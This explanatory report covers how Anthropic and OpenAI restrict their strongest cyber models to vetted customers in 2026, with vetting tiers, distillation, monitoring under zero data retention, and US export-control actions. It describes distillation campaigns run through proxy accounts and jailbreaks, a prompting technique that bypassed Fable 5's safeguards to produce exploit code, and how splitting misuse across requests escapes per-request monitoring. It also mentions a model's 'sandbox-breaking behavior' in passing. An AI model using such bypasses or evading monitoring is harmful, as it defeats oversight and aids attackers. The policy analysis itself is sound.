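# Restricting the strongest AI models to vetted enterprise and government customers

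## What restricted access is and what it is meant to prevent

Restricted access means supplying an AI model only to customers whom the developer or a government has approved. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, sells its strongest cybersecurity model this way. As of November 2026, a penetration-testing firm that has passed Anthropic's checks can use Claude Mythos 5.2 to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Subscribers who have not passed the checks get Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists as the same underlying model. If they ask Fable for an exploit, a classifier (a separate automated system that screens requests or answers) blocks the request and an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*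 (2026).

Both are frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Restricted access is a middle course between selling such a model to anyone with a payment card and keeping it inside the company. Vetting means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the model for, either before it gets access or while it has it. Identity verification, which matches an account to a real person or organisation, is one part of vetting. Some programmes also have access tiers, in which customers who pass a stricter check get a stronger or less restricted model. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, an independent researcher with a passport and a description of their security work can apply for the lowest of three tiers, but only organisations can apply for the other two.

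### How outputs become training data

Approved customers use the model through an API (application programming interface) and do not receive a copy of it. A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and for a commercial frontier model that file stays on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. The customer's software sends a request to those computers, which run the model and send back text. Developers charge for text by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received.

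The text is enough to train another model, though. Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and it can work without any access to the teacher's parameters. Suppose a company wants its own model to get better at programming. It collects a large number of programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and stores each reply next to its prompt. It throws out the bad replies, which is fairly easy with code because one can run it. Then it trains the student on the rest, one token at a time. Given the prompt x and the tokens of the reply so far, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's parameters to make the token that the teacher actually wrote more probable. In symbols, training minimises

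−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the student's probability and the sum runs over all the tokens yₜ of all the stored replies. With enough replies the student starts to handle new tasks in something like the teacher's way.

Distillation is legitimate in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, notes that authorised distillation can draw on the teacher model's internal probabilities and activations. An outsider usually sees only the tokens the teacher picked, not the probabilities of the alternatives, so each reply carries less information and the outsider needs more replies.

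Unauthorised distillation is the same procedure carried out against the terms of the teacher's developer. Companies and governments call it "adversarial", "illicit" or "malicious". It already happens on a large scale, if Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is right to attribute over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories. Copiers most want the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, but the trace contains the steps that lead to it, from which a student can learn a method. Developers typically hide the full trace from customers, but copiers try to extract it. They can also have the teacher grade or correct candidate answers and train the student on its comments, so even a customer who never asks for a solution may be collecting useful training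 data.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, how good the student model becomes depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and partly on how much computing power the copier has. Vetting affects only the supply of outputs.

### What each kind of release leaves to a copier

Developers have roughly five options, from the most open to the most closed.

| Release | Who can use the model | What a copier can get |
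| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | The model itself, plus unlimited outputs with full token probabilities, on machines the developer cannot see |
| Public API | Anyone with an account and a way to pay | As many outputs as money, usage limits and account closures allow; a closed account can reopen under another name |
| Public API with identity verification | Anyone who proves who they are | The same outputs, but every further account takes another real, borrowed or forged identity |
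| Approved customers only | Those who pass vetting | Outputs that come through an approved customer, because it copies the model itself, passes outputs on, or loses control of its account |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Nothing short of a leak or theft, except indirectly, through any public model that the developer has distilled from the internal one |

An open-weight model, in the top row, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. A copier has no need to distil it, and the developer cannot take it back. In the middle rows, the outputs may be identical, but the difficulty of getting an account varies. A proxy reseller, known in the Chinese grey market as a "transfer station", resells access to a model and hides the real user. With a plain public API, the reseller needs little more than accounts and money. Once the developer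 verifies identities, the reseller also needs people or companies willing to lend their names.

Actual releases often straddle two rows, which matters for copying. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model to eleven partner organisations and some forty others, with no public version. An outsider could collect outputs from it only through one of those organisations. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted customers. It reported from early data that over 95% of Fable sessions triggered no safeguard, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. A rival who wanted to copy Mythos's general ability in coding or reasoning therefore had little reason to get past the vetting. The November models are also close: Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark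 of scientific research tasks. Vetting in this form mostly restricts answers about cyberattacks and biology. Mythos Preview is therefore a much clearer test of whether restricted access slows copying, though a public model of the same class appeared about two months later.

### Misuse and copying

People often conflate two aims of restricted access. One is to stop dangerous use of the model, such as cyberattacks or work on weapons. The other is to stop rivals from copying it.

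Developers announced most of their programmes for the first aim. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that came with Mythos Preview, is entirely about software flaws. Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that because attackers could use this ability as well as defenders could, the companies and foundations that maintain the software would get it first. Nolan's *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026) reported the same rationale in Fortune. The announcement warns that such abilities will soon spread to less careful actors, but it attributes this to the general pace of AI progress and does not mention distillation. By June, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running a similar scheme, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are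 now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a way for developers to control their most cyber-capable models while still making money from them.

Anthropic treats copying as a separate problem. Fable 5 came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Mythos 5 launched with the cyber safeguards lifted for the security partners, and the verification programme also adjusts only the cyber safeguards, leaving those for other domains in place. This suggests that Anthropic does not think vetting alone prevents copying.

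These aims should be kept apart because the number of replies needed to do harm differs. A single working exploit can do serious damage, so it makes sense to ask who wants it and why. Someone copying a model gains almost nothing from one reply and needs a great many, most of which look entirely innocent, such as answers to mathematics problems, bug fixes and essay grades. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every distillation method it describes also has benign uses, and that this makes detection hard.

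The evidence that Anthropic asks of applicants for its higher cyber tiers includes testers' certifications, credits for vulnerabilities found and redacted test reports. This is sensible if the worry is that a criminal will pose as a penetration tester, but it gives very little indication of where the model's outputs will be in a year. A genuine defender, such as a security firm with twenty years of published work and many certificates, should pass. It might still train a small model of its own on the replies it has saved, sell its logs, or be bought by a company that wants them.

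Such checks are still of some use against copying. The campaigns that Anthropic described ran through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and a scheme of that size becomes much more expensive if each account needs either a business registration number or a passport and a live selfie. Vetting also identifies whom the developer can pursue if it finds a breach, but finding one generally requires records. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some eligible customers instead have zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not store their requests and answers. Anthropic is testing automated monitoring inside those customers' own systems. Until they adopt it, their past use of the strongest model will be among the hardest to inspect.

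The two aims can conflict. To get software repaired before attackers find the flaws, a developer should want many defenders on the programme, including small firms and volunteers, but each extra customer is another route by which outputs could reach rivals. Keeping outputs from rivals can also help protect software, because a copied model can retain the original model's coding skill with little of its safety training, and whoever runs the copy decides what it will refuse.

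### From GPT-2 to structured access

Developers had withheld models before, on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and explained that the company would withhold the full version for fear of malicious use. OpenAI instead published a version about 8% of the full size. In May it settled on what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals and giving selected research institutions early access to the full model, as MIT Technology Review reported. OpenAI completed the release in November by publishing the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.

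OpenAI found no malicious uses of the GPT-2 versions it had released by August. By then it also knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They could do this without GPT-2's outputs because OpenAI had described the method and the training text came from the open web. Rivals who catch up with a restricted model may also have worked independently, so release dates alone don't establish copying.

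When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights and offered an API, at first only to people it had admitted from a waiting list. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named this kind of arrangement, in which the developer allows controlled, arm's-length interactions with a system instead of handing it over. GPT-2 doesn't fit the definition, because OpenAI released it in stages and each stage gave people a file they could keep. Shevlane argues that the developer has to restrict how people use the system and also stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. He therefore already separated controls on use from controls on reproduction. He also considered the risk that people could copy a model through its outputs, and query quotas as a possible way to slow this. His shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, starts from the fact that laboratories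 were building models with a broad range of capabilities. This makes it hard to decide whether to publish the weights, because doing so gives away the dangerous capabilities along with the harmless ones.

OpenAI dropped the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021, so developers in the countries it served no longer needed approval to use the model. A year later, it opened ChatGPT to anyone who signed up. Developers still kept the weights, but open sign-up became the normal way to sell access to a frontier model until April 2026, when Mythos Preview went to a short list of organisations.

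The evidence on whether vetting slows rivals who train on a model's outputs, and on whom it shuts out, is scattered. Programme documents set out what a developer asks of its customers but do not show that the checks work. Researchers have trained student models on known amounts of output, which gives some idea of how much a copier needs. Developers can measure what happens on their own systems as no outsider can, but they have a commercial and political interest in the result. Officials and journalists have investigated some cases, though the officials have interests of their own. Prices and the dates on which rivals caught up are easier to check but harder to interpret. There is also evidence from other industries, which have vetted their customers for far longer than AI developers have.

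## What the companies' programmes require of customers

Anthropic hand-picked the first customers for its restricted models. When it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It described the forty or so others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Maintainers of open-source software could ask for access through a separate scheme, but the announcement gave nobody else a way to apply.

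Some of the partners compete with Anthropic. Google trains the Gemini models, and Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA also train models. Anthropic included these companies because so much of the world's computing depends on their software. It would hardly have included Google if the list were meant to keep Mythos Preview's outputs away from rivals.

About 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries joined Project Glasswing on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they were chosen because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Many of the new organisations worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report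 that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list.

In the same announcement, Anthropic guessed that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need models of this kind. No company can hand-pick that many customers, so Anthropic needed either a product that uses the model without giving customers direct access to it or a proper application process. It had both by October.

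Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, the company's tool for scanning code, could run on Mythos 5 from 21 August. A US government order had suspended the model for part of that summer. A business customer points the tool at its own code and gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask Mythos anything else. Anthropic said it set this limit because the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. The limit should also hinder anyone trying to copy the model, who would want to choose the questions and see how it works through them, but Anthropic didn't give that as a reason.

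Customers applied through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic had promised in a footnote to the April announcement. By July it was a free scheme with a single level of approval, under which Opus and Sonnet, two less capable lines of Claude models, blocked less legitimate security work. An applicant later published the approval message that Anthropic had sent on 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). In it, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed the submission and adjusted the safeguards on the listed accounts to allow the uses the applicant had described. On 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, added Mythos 5.1 to all of them, and began moving the Glasswing members into the highest.

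### Anthropic's three tiers

Under the rules Anthropic had in force in early December 2026, an applicant signs in to an online portal, verifies as an individual or an organisation, picks a tier, describes their security work and accepts the terms. An individual shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation does the same and also gives the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number.

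The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Besides asking about an organisation's identity and purpose, Anthropic asks it to attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's account in each request its software sends, so anyone who steals one can use the account until the key expires. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys at this tier and require phishing-resistant login. It aims to decide on applications within two days.

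Red Team Access is for people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 members of staff. They must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, and show that they do this work. A testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE list of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the tests in advance. Anthropic aims to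 review applications within two weeks but acknowledges that demand has made it slower.

Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. An applicant has to show that it has permission to test these systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth together with the US government and sets no target date for a decision. Each organisation can have at most 25 users. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company by itself, and Anthropic thinks most operators need only the lowest tier.

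If an applicant for a higher tier qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic grants the lower tier while it continues the review. Applicants it turns down can reapply after seven days.

Some of these rules are easier to enforce than others. Anthropic's console keeps a customer's workspace (a separate area within its account) inactive until the login and key settings comply. If an organisation exceeds its limit on users, all of its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. The organisation attests to its background checks and use of company-controlled devices, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it would detect a false attestation.

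The published checklist doesn't mention shareholders or a parent company, but the reasons for refusal that Anthropic published in October could cover ownership. They include the legal environment in which an organisation operates, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities, and the risk that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass capabilities on. A reviewer could use any of these grounds to turn down a subsidiary of a rival developer, but outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

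### One model under two names

Mythos and Fable have shared one underlying model since version 5, so an approved customer does not get a more intelligent model. Liu, who applied to the programme, describes Mythos 5.1 in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* as identical to Fable 5.1 but with more permissive safeguards. For version 5.2, Anthropic attributes differences in test scores to the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene, and it publishes only a Mythos score for tests of hacking and protein design. Researchers who want fewer restrictions on biology have to apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

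Access to Mythos models has widened a great deal. In April it was limited to about 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic, but by the autumn individual researchers with an ordinary paid subscription could apply. This change helps someone trying to copy the model much more than a further move to a public service would, because recruiting individuals with passports is far easier than getting inside Cisco or JPMorganChase.

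### OpenAI's route

In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before using certain advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which had an automated identity check for individuals and a separate arrangement that gave a limited set of organisations access to models that refuse fewer requests.

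OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing, reads in places like a reply to it. OpenAI wrote that it didn't think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It promised clear, objective criteria and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) drew the same contrast with Anthropic's forty or so organisations. But OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. This version of GPT-5.4 was trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview on 7 May.

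In August OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak, with a tier called Blue for most defenders and one called Red for advanced testing. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how many of a set of requests for advanced attack techniques OpenAI's models completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which customers could get only through Red, completed 95.0%.

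Blue made so little difference because it removes the external screening but keeps the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. For Red, OpenAI trained a different model. OpenAI ran this test internally, using the kind of requests that Red is meant to allow, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary defensive work. They do mean that Blue users weren't getting the dangerous material.

An organisation goes through the following steps, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*:

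1. It fills in an intake form.
2. Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses, e-mails the contact on the form and carries out a "know your business" check.
3. OpenAI does its own review of eligibility and suitability, and decides whether to grant Blue, Red or both.
4. An administrator at the customer turns Daybreak on for particular staff or for a particular software project, because it is off by default.

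In banking, a know-your-business check normally includes finding out who owns the company. OpenAI doesn't list what Persona asks for, so Persona's check may not cover ownership.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme and hold a paid plan. Since the autumn they have also needed a physical security key, a small device they plug in or tap to log in. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret can't leave the device and whose model it can verify at registration. A passkey on a phone isn't enough. This requirement makes it much harder to steal an account or share one remotely among many people, though the owner can still use the account on someone else's behalf.

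OpenAI decides who gets access based on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last criterion fits poorly with the promise of objective criteria, since a reviewer has to judge how useful an applicant is to everyone else. OpenAI also warns that no purchase or contract guarantees access.

The tiers have become stricter with its newest models. At the end of November, the Blue tier reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but users of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra got the standard safeguards unless their organisation had the Red tier.

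OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and at the end of the month organisations with Red access still needed separate approval to use it. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its specialised cyber models to get that rating. The Indian Express reported that it went first to selected Red customers, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks. By default, customers can reach it through the API only from network addresses they have approved, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere. This does not restrict what customers do with the model's replies. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop, adds that OpenAI introduced further identity requirements and closer monitoring of high-risk requests.

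Unlike the Mythos models, GPT-6 Cyber has no public counterpart. OpenAI says it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so a rival who wants GPT-6 Cyber's full capabilities has a reason to get past the vetting.

Google also limited initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, which it announced on 30 September, Business Today reported. The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes.

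| Programme or tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | Who decides | Limits on use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Open-source maintainers, through a separate scheme; Anthropic chose the rest | Importance of the organisation's software; for those who joined in June, security requirements | Anthropic, in June after working with the US government | Defensive security work |
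| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, purpose, login security | Anthropic | No testing or exploit work of the kind that needs Red Team Access |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus proof of testing work and attested staff and device controls | Anthropic | 75 users, all on the named team |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | The same controls and more, plus permission to test and the need for this tier | Anthropic, together with the US government | 25 users, all on the named team |
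| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity and a hardware key for individuals; a business check and purpose for organisations | OpenAI | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate review of eligibility; single sign-on | OpenAI | Authorised testing by the customer's own staff |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red | Separate approval for the model; verified security set-up | OpenAI | API use only from approved addresses by default |

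### What customers may do with the answers

By default, both companies let an approved customer use the model only for its own security work. They differ in how they make exceptions for customers who want to sell something built on it.

Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product. In what it calls a managed service, the approved firm's staff run the model on a client's systems, and the client gets a finished report or patch that those staff have reviewed. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Since the autumn, Anthropic has also accepted applications for products that run a fixed defensive task, provided that the end user can't direct the model or see its raw output and Anthropic can retain the data. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let end users prompt the model. A firm that serves clients without approval breaches the terms and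 can be removed.

OpenAI forbids customers with ordinary Daybreak access to resell it, pass other people's requests through it or build it into anything for outsiders. Security vendors can get an exemption by joining the partner programme that OpenAI launched in June. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that approved vendors could now use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in what they sell, whereas earlier customers had mostly worked on systems that they owned or had permission to test. According to OpenAI, partners can use Blue or Red in security products, managed services and client work.

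Under these rules, a proxy reseller who enrolled in either programme and sold the access on would be in breach from the first request, and nobody would need to prove that the buyer was training a model. Anthropic's ban on raw output also limits what even a legitimate client can collect, but the approved firm itself sees the raw output and can save it.

In its April announcement of Glasswing, Anthropic said it expected partners to share information and best practices with one another "to the extent they're able", and promised to publish within 90 days whatever it could disclose about lessons learned and flaws fixed. For unrepaired flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing it now. Withholding details protects users while a patch is being prepared, but it also meant that outsiders depended on Anthropic and its partners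 for nearly everything they knew about how the restricted model was being used.

### What the developer can see

Anthropic and OpenAI both want to monitor what approved customers do, and much misuse is visible only when several requests are read together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an explanation of how requests that each look like ordinary research can add up to an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that when a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI's existing safety systems assess each interaction separately.

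Copying is even harder to spot when the developer doesn't store requests, because the only sign of it is a pattern of thousands of similar problems, sent at a steady rate and often with the same instructions about how to lay out the reasoning. The developer can still see from its bills that a customer used a great many tokens, but it can't go back and read what they were for.

Anthropic has relaxed its rule on data retention over the year. In April, organisations with zero data retention were ineligible, according to the application form in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. By July, Anthropic let them in if they set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Since October, organisations that already had an exemption for Fable or Mythos have been able to keep it throughout the programme for internal work. Anthropic probably relaxed the rule because banks and hospitals, which are among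 the defenders it most wants to reach, have good reasons to want such terms.

OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of the text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By November OpenAI generally required this system for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. Anthropic's planned equivalent, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is the automated monitoring inside customers' own systems. A system that connects related requests could in principle detect copying as well as hacking, but both companies have presented theirs as protection against misuse.

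OpenAI wrote in April that when organisations reach its models through a third party, such as a cloud platform, it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with part of this problem by approving cloud customers themselves. To use Mythos through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models from many companies, a customer has to link its Amazon account in Anthropic's portal and get approval. Access follows about five business days later. OpenAI also has to approve anyone who wants to use Daybreak through Bedrock.

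How approved customers are monitored depends partly on the cloud service they use. By default, Anthropic requires that its staff be able to review requests that an automated system has flagged. Bedrock doesn't yet support this, so until the new safeguards arrive, Anthropic has limited the programme there to organisations with an exemption from data retention, whose records it has agreed not to keep. On one of Google's cloud services, by contrast, Anthropic requires customers to turn on data sharing for every model and location they use.

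### Refusal and removal

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names distillation in its published programme rules as a reason for refusing an applicant. The closest they come is Anthropic's concern that someone could divert, pass on or repurpose the capabilities, which it raises mainly about governments and military customers, and OpenAI's ban on resale and proxying. OpenAI's omission is a little surprising, because the company said at the launch of GPT-6 Cyber that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to distil its models.

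Approval for a cyber programme doesn't permit distillation, because both companies' general terms still forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. But the published criteria don't require reviewers to ask applicants whether they train models, what they do with saved replies or who else will get them. The developer therefore has to notice any breach of the general terms after granting access.

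Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under OpenAI's more mechanical rules for individuals, someone who turns off the required account security, or no longer has a qualifying hardware key, can lose approval. They then have to correct the setting, verify their identity again and reapply, and reapproval isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

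The only sizeable removal of access in these documents resulted from a technical fault, not misconduct. OpenAI found the fault in its own verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected, apologised, and told their owners to apply again. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users describe failing the new check with accounts that otherwise seemed eligible. OpenAI didn't explain whether the fault had let people in without a proper check. The two companies don't state in their programme rules how many applicants they have refused, how many attestations they have audited, or whether they have ever expelled a customer for copying a model.

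## When the government approved the customers

In June 2026 the US government began to make some of these decisions itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models three days after their launch, and two weeks later he listed the organisations that could regain access to one of them. The same day, OpenAI launched its new models to about 20 customers whose names the government had seen.

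| Date (2026) | Step | Who acted | Authority claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 April | Memorandum NSTM-4 on distillation | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Guidance to federal agencies |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409, with a review of models before release | President Trump | Presidential powers; voluntary for companies |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for any foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick | Export control law |
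| 26 June | Exemption for listed users of Mythos 5 | Lutnick | Export control law |
| 26 June | Preview of GPT-5.6 for about 20 customers | OpenAI | A request from the government |
| 30 June | End of the licence requirement; Fable 5 back the next day | Lutnick | Export control law |
| 9 July | Public release of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None needed |

### A memorandum about copying, an order about hacking

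NSTM-4 dealt only with copying, in what the White House office called industrial-scale distillation campaigns by foreign entities, mainly based in China. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the campaigns relied on coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

Asia Times reported that the administration promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Developers could still sell to whomever they liked. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from IAPS, a think tank that favours stronger action, also called for specific accountability mechanisms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill containing some such mechanisms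 the day before. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

The June order was mostly about hacking. Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June was less ambitious. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a review in four steps:

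1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
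4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. It also gives no criteria for choosing them, beyond the general aims of secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure.

Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House presented the order as balancing innovation and security and wrote that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, so it was still unfinished when Lutnick acted.

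### Eighteen days in June

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

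Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It could have kept serving Americans only if it had already collected proof of who they were.

Anthropic had to infer the government's concern from what officials told it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

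If that's right, the suspension kept nothing from hackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a stake in the answer and tested only the technique in the Amazon report, so officials might have known of something worse. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July, testifying that it rested on the government's own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, does such assessments, but he gave no findings in the exchanges that S&P Global reported. He also confirmed the directive hadn't gone through an interagency review and said it didn't need one. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had taken his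 concerns to the White House before the letter went out.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view of the old safeguards correctly, it's hard to see why the government needed to pull the model.

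Mythos 5 came back first. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use the model. He dropped the licence requirement for a list of specific entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. This is the firmest evidence that the government approved customers, because the list came with a legal document. Anthropic described the listed organisations only as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

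Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, but it wrote that it was still coordinating with the government over doing so.

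### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI cited no legal order for its own restriction. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The preview covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so holding Terra back can't have protected much.

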